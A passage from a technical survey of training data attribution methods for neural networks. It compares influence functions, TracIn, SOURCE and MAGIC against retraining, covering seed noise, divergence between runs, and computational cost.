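$$d_{t+1} \le (1+\eta_t A)\,d_t + \eta_t\,C\varepsilon.$$

The last term is the new difference that the altered loss adds at this step, and the factor $1+\eta_t A$ allows the existing difference to grow. Over a whole run these factors multiply. With $\Lambda$ for the sum of all the learning rates, their Theorem 3 gives

$$d_T \le C\varepsilon\,\Lambda\left(1 + e^{2A\Lambda}\right).$$

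The exponential is about 7 when $A\Lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $A\Lambda$ is 5. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that after enough training, the distance may be too large for a first-order expansion.

They acknowledge that the bound is pessimistic. It assumes that the loss curves downwards as strongly as possible in every direction, although upward curvature pulls the runs together. In the earlier run on 0, 1 and 5, $A$ is 1 and $\Lambda$ reaches 10 after 100 steps. The exponential is then almost 500 million, but removing the 5 moves the final parameter by only 1.5.

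A linear prediction can stay accurate even when the difference between two runs grows exponentially. If every step multiplies the difference by 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps, but doubling the initial difference still doubles the final one. Unrolling would predict this growth exactly. The prediction fails once the runs are so far apart that they encounter different curvature.

Schioppa and colleagues continued training the language model BERT and a ResNet image classifier from saved checkpoints, with extra weight $\varepsilon$ on 16 training examples. The distance from the unaltered run grew exponentially with the summed learning rate, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the fitted growth rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130, depending on $\varepsilon$. If the distance had been proportional to $\varepsilon$, the rate would have been the same for every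 $\varepsilon$, so the variation suggests that the response was not linear over the range they tried.

### Fading influence

In the experiment mentioned earlier, TracIn scores from one BERT checkpoint predicted the first few steps of further training well. Schioppa and colleagues also tested the predictions over many more steps, for both BERT and the ResNet. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples. For each training example $x$, they continued training from a checkpoint with $\tfrac{1}{100}\ell(x,\theta)$ subtracted from the loss at every step, keeping the batch order and all other randomness fixed. At each step they calculated the Pearson correlation between the 512 actual changes in test loss and the scores from the starting checkpoint. They repeated this with new examples, 25 times for BERT and nine times for the ResNet.

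For BERT, the correlation was good at first but soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for the language model T5 and for a vision transformer. Training BERT with SGD instead of Adam slowed the fading but did not prevent it.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that researchers should not judge them against retraining from scratch. They suggest using the scores to correct mistakes through brief further training. For a misclassified test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, gave them the test example's correct label, and trained on them for up to 50 steps. This corrected far more of BERT's mistakes than relabelling random examples of the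 same class. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

The fading experiment is good evidence against using scores from one checkpoint to predict an example's effect over a long run. It is weaker evidence against tracking that effect through the run, because it kept the scores fixed while the model changed and did not test an unrolled estimate that followed each step.

The change in the loss was also much larger than removing one example would cause. Removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images subtracts $\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}$ of its loss from the average, so subtracting $\tfrac{1}{100}$ is a change 500 times as large. The effect of a real removal should therefore stay predictable for longer. But if the distance between runs grows exponentially, a smaller change only delays the point at which the prediction fails.

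### Why some runs stay predictable

Later work made more accurate predictions for smooth training. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, differentiates through every training step. When they removed a random 1% of the data, its predictions for complete runs correlated almost perfectly with the results of retraining. This contradicts the general claim that first-order estimates fail over long runs, but it does not show that every training routine is predictable, because they used smooth routines and sometimes had to modify standard ones. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) checks such estimates by retraining from a stored optimiser state with the data in the same order, and also finds that their validity depends on the training recipe.

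Predictability also depends on the stage of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that even extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity falls rapidly as training continues. This may explain why MAGIC works better when the starting point is a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps. It also suggests that fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, should usually be more predictable than training from scratch.

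Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured this sensitivity for a single piece of text. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a short passage about a real person, about an invented person, or made of random characters. In the fourth, they left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200.

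Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a readable passage predicted it better than models with the same seed that had seen the other one. The difference in loss was 0.039 for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person, and each difference had the same sign in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect either difference. The evidence of fading is better for the invented person, because the final test could have detected a difference as small as 0.025. For the real person, the smallest detectable difference was 0.079, so the test could have missed the effect even if it had not faded.

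The parameters still differed a lot, with a changed run and its unchanged twin 44.1% as far apart as two runs with different seeds. But along the straight line between the twins' parameters, the loss rose above its values at the endpoints by only 3.0% as much as it did between runs with different seeds. The changed run had probably moved a long way within the same low-loss valley. A linear approximation in the parameters may be poor over such a distance, even when the outputs hardly differ.

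The size of the rise in loss also did not depend detectably on which passage the model had seen. Much of one example's effect on the parameters may therefore result from changing the batch even slightly, and have little to do with the example's content.

### One example against seed noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of removing one training example with the variation between training runs. They used training sets small enough that they could retrain models without each example, with 150 MNIST images of three handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each version of the data, they trained ten models and usually kept the last five checkpoints of each. They then tested whether removing a training image changed the average loss on each test image by more than chance would explain.

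Such a test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the removal had no effect. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. When both the initialisation and the batches were random, the average p-value for a small convolutional network was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. With a fixed initialisation, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so initialisation was the larger source of noise.

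Larger or more complex networks were noisier. These are the average p-values with a fixed initialisation and random batches (the CIFAR-10 column uses only the last checkpoint of each run):

| Network | MNIST, three digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer with small trainable adapters | 0.786 | 0.777 |

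If no image had any effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5. The higher averages suggest that the test was not perfectly calibrated, so comparisons between settings are more informative than the exact values.

Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect in most of their experiments, but such pairs were rare. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for these pairs. However, finding the pairs requires training many models, and a stable score doesn't reliably identify them, because a method can give nearly the same score for every seed even when the real effect varies widely. For example, on MNIST with random initialisation, the normalised dot product of the final gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while the real effects had 0.331.

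In a realistic data set, one example is a much smaller share of the whole. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse trained models on random halves of data sets, with at least 20 seeds for each half, in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). They divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of data. The median ratio was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering data set, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. So on CIFAR-10, changing the seed affected the output more than changing half the training images did.

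These ratios allow a rough estimate for one example. Suppose that the effects of $n$ examples simply add up and have a typical size $\tau$. Each example is present in half of the subsets, so it contributes $\tau^2/4$ to the variance, and together they contribute $n\tau^2/4$. If $q$ is the measured ratio, the standard deviation due to the seed is

$$\sigma = \tau\sqrt{\frac{qn}{4}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with $n = 50{,}000$ and $q = 3.43$, the standard deviation across runs, $\sigma$, is about 207 times the typical effect of one image. The difference between the average of $R$ runs with the image and the average of $R$ runs without it has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. Reducing that error to the size of the effect would take about 86,000 runs of each kind. For GPT-2, with 4,656 pieces of text, it would take about 900 of each. Some examples have much larger effects, so a few may be measurable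 with far fewer runs.

Seed noise can also make a good method look bad. Vary and colleagues show that if the ideal Pearson correlation with the true averages is $r$, averaging $R$ runs per subset lowers it to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+q/R}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Researchers can estimate $q$ and correct the score by retraining each subset with at least two seeds. The corrected score is a fairer evaluation of the method, but it doesn't make a single example's average effect easier to measure.

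### The case for fixing the seed

Ilyas and Engstrom split prediction error into a reducible part and seed variance. In the CIFAR-10 estimate, seed variance accounts for almost all of the error. If we want to predict the output of one new run after removing a typical image, knowing the exact average effect would reduce the expected squared error by only about 0.002% compared with ignoring the removal.

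They therefore propose fixing the seed. One pair of runs then measures the same-run effect without random error, even when the effect is small, and the result describes a model that already exists rather than an average over models that nobody trained.

One reason to prefer the average, given by Bae and colleagues, is that the effect of removing an example from any single run "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". Fixing the seed makes the effect reproducible, but not necessarily typical. Suppose removing an example raises a test loss by 0.2 with one seed and lowers it by 0.2 with another. Both are real same-run effects, but we can't use either to predict what removing the example would do with a new seed.

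The phrase "same run" is also ambiguous, because after removing an example, a developer could leave its place in the batch empty or move every later example forward to fill the gap. The two versions should give similar models if the run is stable, but they could give quite different ones, even with the same seed, if the run is very sensitive to small changes. Defining a same-run effect therefore requires an exact rule for handling the batches, and the effect is most meaningful when reasonable rules give similar results.

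### Predicting how the distribution changes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the seed's variation as part of the answer. Training on a data set $D$ with random seeds produces a distribution of models, and so a distribution $P_D$ of any chosen output. Distributional attribution predicts how this distribution changes when the data changes. The influence of an example $z$ is

$$\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

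where $\Delta$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. It could be the difference in means, which gives the average effect, or the difference in variances. It could also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

Suppose three seeds give outputs of 4, 5 and 6 with an example, and 2, 5 and 8 without it. Removing the example leaves the mean at 5 but raises the variance from 0.67 to 6. When both lists have the same number of outputs, we can find the Wasserstein distance by sorting them, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences. Here it is 1.63, which reflects the change in spread even though the average effect is zero.

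To estimate the new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds.
2. For each model, use unrolling or an influence function to estimate how removing the chosen examples would change its parameters or output.
3. Add these changes, and treat the results as samples from the distribution without the examples.
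4. Compare the original and predicted samples using the chosen measure.

Forward unrolling calculates the effect of an example or group alongside ordinary training. This avoids storing earlier states but needs a separate calculation for each example or group.

They tested this on a neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. When they removed a fixed part of the training data, the predicted distributions were closer than the original ones to those obtained by retraining, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. In a second experiment, on MNIST, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should make an output vary less between seeds. When they retrained without those images, the output did vary less. These results support the approach on small networks but don't show how many models a developer would need to detect one example's effect on a large network.

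A method can correctly predict the distribution of outputs across seeds even when its prediction for every individual seed is wrong. If it predicts an output of 2 for seed A and 8 for seed B, but retraining gives 8 for A and 2 for B, the predicted distribution is still exactly right. Distributional attribution may therefore remain possible when training is too sensitive to predict the effect on a particular run.

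### Influence functions without convexity

Convexity is not necessary for influence functions to agree with unrolling after long training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this for SGD with independently drawn batches, under these conditions:

1. The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example are bounded and change smoothly enough.
2. The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. A learning rate proportional to $1/t$ satisfies this.
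3. The parameters, and the unrolled estimate of how they respond to the removal, stay bounded.
4. At the local minima, the removed example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss has zero curvature.
5. The non-zero curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value.
6. Near the minima, training with infinitely small steps converges fast enough, and at a uniform rate.

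If a run then converges to the set of local minima, the unrolled change in parameters approaches

$$\frac1n\left(H^{+}g + v\right).$$

Here $g$ is the removed example's gradient, and $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and ignores the flat directions. The vector $v$ lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run, so the influence function gives the limit only outside those directions. The theorem does not cover runs that converge to a saddle point, where the authors expect the unrolled response to grow without limit.

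This doesn't contradict the exponential bound of Schioppa and colleagues, which allows small differences to grow, because the third condition here assumes that the unrolled response stays bounded. The theorem compares two estimates of a slope, so it doesn't show that the slope predicts the effect of removing an example entirely. The limit can also take a very long time to reach. With a learning rate of $0.1/t$ at step $t$, the rates sum to only about 1.4 over a million steps. Along a direction of curvature 0.1, the response to a constant gradient would by then have reached 13% of its final value.

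In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 during training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The output's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so ignoring $v$ made little difference there.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without following a training run. They assume that training produces parameters with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss rises. When this distribution concentrates almost entirely on the global minima of the loss, shifting each model by its influence function is the best first-order way to turn the distribution of models trained with an example into the distribution trained without it. This result requires the removed example to have the same loss at every global minimum, so it doesn't cover cases where some of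 the best models have learned the example and others have not.

### One deployed model or a training procedure

Even exact calculations of influence can give different answers, depending on which effect they measure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed this with a logistic regression on images of clothing, for which they could compute the effects accurately. The ranking of training examples changed when they gave an example more weight instead of removing it. The ranking after one more training step was almost unrelated to the one given by the inverse Hessian. Measuring the effect on one class's score instead of the test loss also changed the ranking considerably. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify the output, the change to the data and the training process before they compare methods.

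An engineer who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular wrong answer should ask about the same-run effect, because other seeds might not have produced that answer. The average effect is more useful for deciding whether to remove some data before training the next model, since nobody knows in advance how the next seed will turn out. Someone who wants training to produce consistent models needs to know how the data affects the whole distribution, especially its spread.

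If a publisher asks how a model would behave without a certain book, which effect to estimate depends on the publisher's claim. The same-run effect is relevant if the claim is that the book caused one particular output of the deployed model. If the publisher claims that the developer's models generally benefit from the book, the average effect is relevant, and a single pair of runs would be weak evidence for that claim, even if both used the same seed.

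## How well does each method predict retraining, and what does it cost?

Researchers test attribution methods against different effects, so the published scores do not all measure the same thing. Bae and colleagues compare SOURCE's predictions with averages over many retrained models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed and compare MAGIC's predictions with single retrained runs, and *MathaMAGICal* does the same for short stretches of longer runs. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) starts with a finished model and measures how one example affects further training.

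| Test | Target | Data removed | Seed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Average effect | Usually half | Averaged over 5 to 100 runs | LDS |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Same-run effect | 1% to 20% | Fixed | LDS |
| *MathaMAGICal* | Same-run effect, mostly over short windows | Random subsets | Fixed | LDS |
| Wei and colleagues | Effect on further training | One example | Averaged over 100 seeds | Cosine similarity |

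Scores from different rows can't be compared directly. The effect of removing half the data is much harder to approximate linearly than the effect of removing 1%, and leftover seed noise lowers the scores in the first row but not in the second. A comparison is fair only between methods tested on the same models and the same removals.

### Removing half the data

Bae and colleagues' most complete comparison uses a three-layer network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They retrained the network on 100 random halves of the data and calculated the LDS twice, once for scores from a single training run and once for scores averaged over ten runs.

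| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Feldman and Zhang's retraining estimate | – | 0.11 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.03 either side, so the particular halves drawn do not explain SOURCE's lead. Averaging over ten runs more than tripled TRAK's score, as we might expect of a method designed to combine several models. Averaging barely changed TracInCP's score, which suggests that seed noise is not TracInCP's main problem.

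Hydra uses every training step, yet on this task it scored no better than TracInCP with six checkpoints. Both methods leave out the Hessians, and without them, using more of the training steps helped little.

Feldman and Zhang's method shows that direct retraining can also give poor estimates. Here it used 512 models, each trained on a random half of the data. About 256 of them were trained on any given image, but their training sets also differed from the others' by thousands of other images, and that variation hides most of the effect of any one image.

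Damping may explain part of the gap between SOURCE and influence functions. Bae and colleagues used damping of only $10^{-8}$ for the influence functions. The network trained for about 1,900 steps with a learning rate of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, which gives a total effective learning rate of about 560. By SOURCE's formula, a run of that length corresponds to damping of about 0.002, nearly 200,000 times the value they used. SOURCE with a single segment, which in effect uses this larger damping, worked well in their tests, although three segments usually worked better. Setting the damping for influence functions from the length of the run might therefore close some of the gap.

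The tests also covered regression on small tabular datasets, classification of digits and photographs, text classification with BERT, and language modelling with GPT-2. With scores from one run, SOURCE consistently had the highest LDS. With scores averaged over ten runs, another method scored higher only on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9.

In a second experiment, Bae and colleagues removed the training examples ranked as most helpful instead of random ones. For each of 100 test examples that all five original models classified correctly, they removed a method's top-ranked training examples, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the new models got the test example wrong. Removing the examples SOURCE picked caused more errors than removing those picked by the other methods, even on CIFAR-10. The two experiments can disagree because this one depends only on the top of the ranking, while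 random halves include examples from the whole ranking.

### Models that stop early or train in two stages

Those networks had trained nearly to convergence, where influence functions should do best. Bae and colleagues also tested networks far from convergence, training them for only three epochs on the concrete-strength data and on FashionMNIST after replacing 30% of the target values or labels with random ones. Influence functions usually do better than TracIn, but here they did worse on both datasets. SOURCE did best on both.

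This fits the earlier analysis, in which TracIn approximates unrolling more closely when training is short. The small damping constant is also an even worse fit for a short run. On FashionMNIST, the three-epoch run had a total effective learning rate of about 28, which corresponds to damping of about 0.04.

The experiment changed both the length of training and the quality of the labels, so either could have affected how the methods ranked. Their tests on linear models give cleaner evidence about early stopping. They stopped a linear regression and a logistic regression after three epochs, without adding any wrong labels. SOURCE with one segment again predicted retraining better than influence functions at every removal fraction they tried.

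One two-stage experiment trained a network on images of digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. It removed examples from the first stage, repeated both stages, and measured the effect on test images from the second stage. A similar experiment trained a ResNet-50 on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on paintings.

Influence functions and TRAK had to combine the two stages, while SOURCE could score the first one separately. SOURCE had the best results, and in both these tests and the three-epoch ones, its scores from one run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten. This is good evidence that accounting for later training helps, at least on networks of this size. The largest model in any of the experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

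### Removing 1% with a fixed seed

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three tasks:

1. A ResNet-9 trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 12 epochs, with the loss on 50 test images as the outputs.
2. GPT-2 fine-tuned for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, with the loss on 50 test passages.
3. Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. Only a small set of added parameters changed during training. The outputs were the losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

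With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions did no better than chance. MAGIC correctly predicted the size of the losses as well as their order. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed increased to 20%.

The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, because it measured same-run effects and TRAK's target is closer to the average effect. Suppose the same-run effect of each subset is the sum of an average effect, with variance $A$ across subsets, and an unrelated part that depends on the seed, with variance $B$. A perfect estimate of the average effect would then have a correlation with the same-run effect of

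$$\sqrt{\frac{A}{A+B}}.$$

If $B$ were 15 times as large as $A$, this would be 0.25. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0.25 how well the older methods predict the average over seeds. The result does show that they are poor substitutes for MAGIC for questions about one particular run.

Although the test removed 500 images at once (1% of CIFAR-10), MAGIC's scores for individual images are probably accurate overall too. If the effects of separate examples add up, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual effects is the same for random subsets of a fixed size as for individual examples. MAGIC predicts a subset's effect by summing individual scores, and its near-perfect predictions suggest that the effects did nearly add up. However, examples with large effects dominate this correlation, so it could stay high even if the scores for images with small effects were wrong.

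### Removing one example at a time

When Bae and colleagues removed a single example from their networks' training data, the scores fell sharply. This did not happen with simpler linear and logistic regression models, for which they could calculate the exact optimum before and after each removal. In those models, the scores rose as they removed fewer examples, as expected from the mathematics, and remained high when they removed only one.

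Seed noise is the most likely reason for the opposite pattern in networks. At the noise level Vary and colleagues measured for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would have an expected correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured effects after 20 runs per removal. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with five runs per removal, it would be about 0.10. A low score in such a test is therefore almost no evidence of the method's quality.

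Direct tests on single examples have been more informative when noise was low, as in Koh and Liang's test on logistic regression and Wang and colleagues' test on a small network.

The smallest removal that Ilyas and Engstrom report is 1%, so they do not directly test MAGIC on removing single examples. Such a test would be practical on CIFAR-10. With a fixed seed, each removal needs only one retraining run, which takes three to five minutes on one GPU, judging by their figures. Testing 100 images would take five to eight hours.

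### Following a model as it learns arithmetic

The CIFAR-10 run lasted only 600 steps. *MathaMAGICal* applies MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps and to short windows within training. The researchers trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. The training problems included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, for example starting with 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3.

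MAGIC's calculation broke down on the full run of the smaller model, leaving 44.7% of the training blocks (512 tokens of text each) without a finite score. Its derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. At 0.45% a step, it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{59}$ over the whole run, while the largest number in the common 32-bit format is about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

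A more precise number format would not solve the underlying problem. With a derivative that large, the linear prediction for even a tiny change early in training is far greater than any change the real loss could undergo, so the derivative no longer describes the effect of removing a block.

The researchers then limited the size of the derivative during the backward pass, without changing the training run itself. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each test used just 12 subsets, and a single correlation over 12 pairs must exceed about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance. The scores may have had some predictive value, but they were much less accurate than MAGIC's scores on shorter runs.

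Short windows worked much better. The researchers loaded a checkpoint, trained for 100 more steps on new text, and scored the blocks used in those steps. They then removed subsets of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint. For the larger model, they chose four checkpoints at which it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of the windows and lowest, at 0.86 or more, in the one where the skill was just appearing. Dot products of gradients at a single checkpoint barely correlated with the retraining results.

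On the smaller model, extending the window to 400 steps reduced the LDS from at least 0.90 to −0.08. Growth of 0.45% a step would multiply the derivative by only six over 400 steps, so overflow probably does not explain this failure. Windows with smaller batches also failed, but the researchers changed the number of steps and the batch size together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Even when the calculation works within a window, it shows only which blocks affect the loss at the end of those 100 steps. To find which blocks affect the finished model, we would have to follow each effect through the rest of training, where the calculation broke down.

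### Accurate rankings that do not transfer

The same experiments show that a correct ranking for one run may be of little use in predicting the ranking for another. The researchers scored the same blocks with different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The rank correlations between the scores were between −0.01 and 0.09, so a block that helped in one run was about as likely as any other to help in the next.

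Broader patterns did carry over. The arithmetic text came in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short programs. Worked examples and single facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. The models were sensitive to this kind of text, but individual blocks could raise or lower the loss.

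The researchers measured the overall benefit of each form by deleting it from eight epochs of continued training, starting when the skill was just appearing, with three seeds per deletion. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks. Deleting single facts reduced the number to 126, while deleting code or verbal descriptions made little difference. Ranking the four forms by their effect on the loss gave the same order as the attribution results, but two rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

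This difference between blocks and forms of text matters for tests based on a known property. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled study of this kind with GPT-2, checking whether the highest-scoring training examples had a property the researchers already knew about. TracIn's test on mislabelled images is similar. A method that put worked examples at the top of its ranking but ordered them at random would pass a test that only counts worked examples, even though it could not predict which of them helps and which harms. Such tests can show that a method finds relevant data, but they do not measure the accuracy of its LOO estimates.

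### Computing time and storage

The compute a method needs depends on how much of the training run it uses and how much work it can share between queries. A query is one output that we want to explain, such as the loss on one test example. In the table, $T$ is the number of training steps, $C$ the number of checkpoints and $L$ the number of segments.

| | Influence functions (EK-FAC) | TracInCP | SOURCE | MAGIC |
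|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved states | Final parameters | $C$ checkpoints | $C$ checkpoints | About $\log T$ training states |
| Work for the first query | About two passes over the data for curvature and one for gradients | $C$ passes for gradients | About $C$ times as much as influence functions | About $T + T\log T$ training steps |
| Main extra memory | Curvature factors | Gradients | Curvature factors for each segment | Stored states, and memory to differentiate a step |
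| Each extra query | One test gradient, an inverse-Hessian product, and dot products | $C$ test gradients and dot products | One test gradient, products for $L$ segments, and dot products | Another backward pass through training |

The dot products require a gradient for every training example, and recomputing these gradients takes another pass over the data. A program can avoid this by processing many queries together or by saving the gradients. For a network with five million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the saved gradients would fill about a terabyte. TRAK makes saving them practical because it randomly projects each gradient down to fewer numbers. Bae and colleagues used 20,480 numbers per gradient for their ResNet-9, and at that size 50,000 gradients fill about 4 gigabytes.

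A faster version of SOURCE averages the parameters in each segment instead of the gradients and Hessians. It takes about $L$ times as much computation as influence functions, which is three times with the usual settings, compared with six for standard SOURCE. On FashionMNIST, its LDS was 0.42, compared with 0.46 for standard SOURCE and 0.30 for influence functions.

MAGIC's stored states are larger than parameter-only checkpoints. For GPT-2 trained with Adam, one state contains three numbers per parameter and takes about 1.5 gigabytes. Thirty such states, enough for the earlier 1,000-step example, would take 45 gigabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for six parameter-only checkpoints.

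Ilyas and Engstrom find that each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. On CIFAR-10 this took about 15 minutes for one test image, and they report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But most of the computation in those two methods does not depend on the number of queries, so by these figures MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 test images. Explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one at a time with MAGIC would take about 100 days.

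These timings depend heavily on the settings. TRAK takes longer when it averages more models, and most of EK-FAC's running time goes to estimating the curvature. Counting passes over the data can be misleading, because a pass that computes curvature or a separate gradient for each example may take much longer than an ordinary training epoch.

### Sharing the work between queries

MAGIC needs only one backward pass to estimate how each training example affects the average loss on 1,000 test questions, because that average is a single output. It needs 1,000 separate calculations only if an engineer wants a separate answer for each question.

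The replayed training states are also the same for every query, so a program could carry several vectors backwards together and share the replay among them. Each vector would still need its own second-derivative calculation at every step.

Sketched metadifferentiation, a technique from September 2026, aims to make many queries cheaper. A sketch is a small random summary of a large object. Sketching is possible here because the backward calculation is linear in the vector it starts from. Let $\delta_z$ be the estimated change in the final parameters when we remove example $z$. MAGIC's estimate of the effect is then $\nabla f^\top\delta_z$. Instead of starting a backward pass from each test gradient $\nabla f$, we could proceed as follows:

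1. Draw $k$ random vectors $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with independent, normally distributed entries of mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Run one backward pass from each vector. Pass $j$ gives $r_j^\top\delta_z$ for every training example at once.
3. For each query, compute its test gradient and combine the saved numbers:

$$\nabla f^\top\delta_z \;\approx\; \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\nabla f^\top r_j\big)\big(r_j^\top\delta_z\big).$$

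After the $k$ backward passes, a new query needs only one test gradient and some dot products. The approximation is correct on average, and its typical error relative to the true value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/c^2}{k}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\nabla f$ and $\delta_z$. If $c$ is 0.1, a sketch with 100 vectors has an error about as large as the effect itself, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 10,000 vectors. Purely random vectors therefore save work only when there are a great many queries or when rough estimates are enough.

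Choosing the vectors to suit the queries can greatly reduce the number of backward passes needed. If the gradients of 1,000 test questions all lie close to a 50-dimensional subspace, perhaps because the questions are similar, then 50 backward passes, one for each dimension, would give nearly the same estimates as 1,000 separate ones.

### When only the final weights are available

Someone who downloads a model usually can't repeat its training. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, all of which include the training data:

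| Also available | Methods that can run |
|---|---|
| Final parameters | Influence functions, gradient products at the final model, TRAK with one model, further training |
| Checkpoints and training details such as learning rates | The same, plus TracInCP and SOURCE |
| The complete training procedure | All of these, plus TRAK with many models, MAGIC and full retraining |

A developer who has the training program but not the original seed and batch order can use MAGIC to explain a new run, but not the original one.

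With only the final parameters, we can't go back to see what an example contributed during training. Wei and colleagues therefore ask how sensitive the finished model is to each example. Let $\theta_K(D)$ be the parameters after $K$ more training steps on the data $D$, starting from the final model. Their measure for an example $z$ is

$$a(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta_K(D\setminus z)) - f(\theta_K(D))\big],$$

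where the average is over random batch orders. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of further training itself. In the experiments, they found that this sometimes left a bias, so they subtracted the average result over all the left-out examples instead.

They tested single removals on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on a set of film reviews. For each tabular dataset, they left out 100 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and repeated the further training with 100 seeds for each, which took about 10,000 runs per dataset. They compared the results with each method's scores using cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other, so it ignores errors in overall scale.

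On tabular data, Grad-Dot agreed well with the early part of further training, but less well later. Influence functions computed with CG or LiSSA stayed accurate for longer, and sometimes improved, but never matched Grad-Dot's early peak. DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, behaved much like Grad-Dot. TRAK with one model did poorly. All the methods agreed much less with further training on photographs and film reviews, so none can reliably replace it for models trained on such data.

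The geometric series from earlier helps explain the pattern, since Grad-Dot approximates the effect of a few steps better and the influence function is better for many. By the same reasoning, the right damping depends on the amount of further training, and Wei and colleagues suggest that adjusting it could combine the strengths of both. The series does not explain why influence functions stayed below the early peak. Wei and colleagues may not have run the further training for long enough, or the Hessian approximations may be too inaccurate.

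Averaging over more seeds brought the measured effects closer to the predictions in every case. Ten or twenty seeds gave most of the benefit of 100, so a developer could run a similar check with much less compute.

Wei and colleagues also derive a correction for models that have not converged. If $\Delta$ is the change in parameters that further training on all the data would cause, they replace the example's gradient $g$ in the influence function with

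$$g + H_z\Delta,$$

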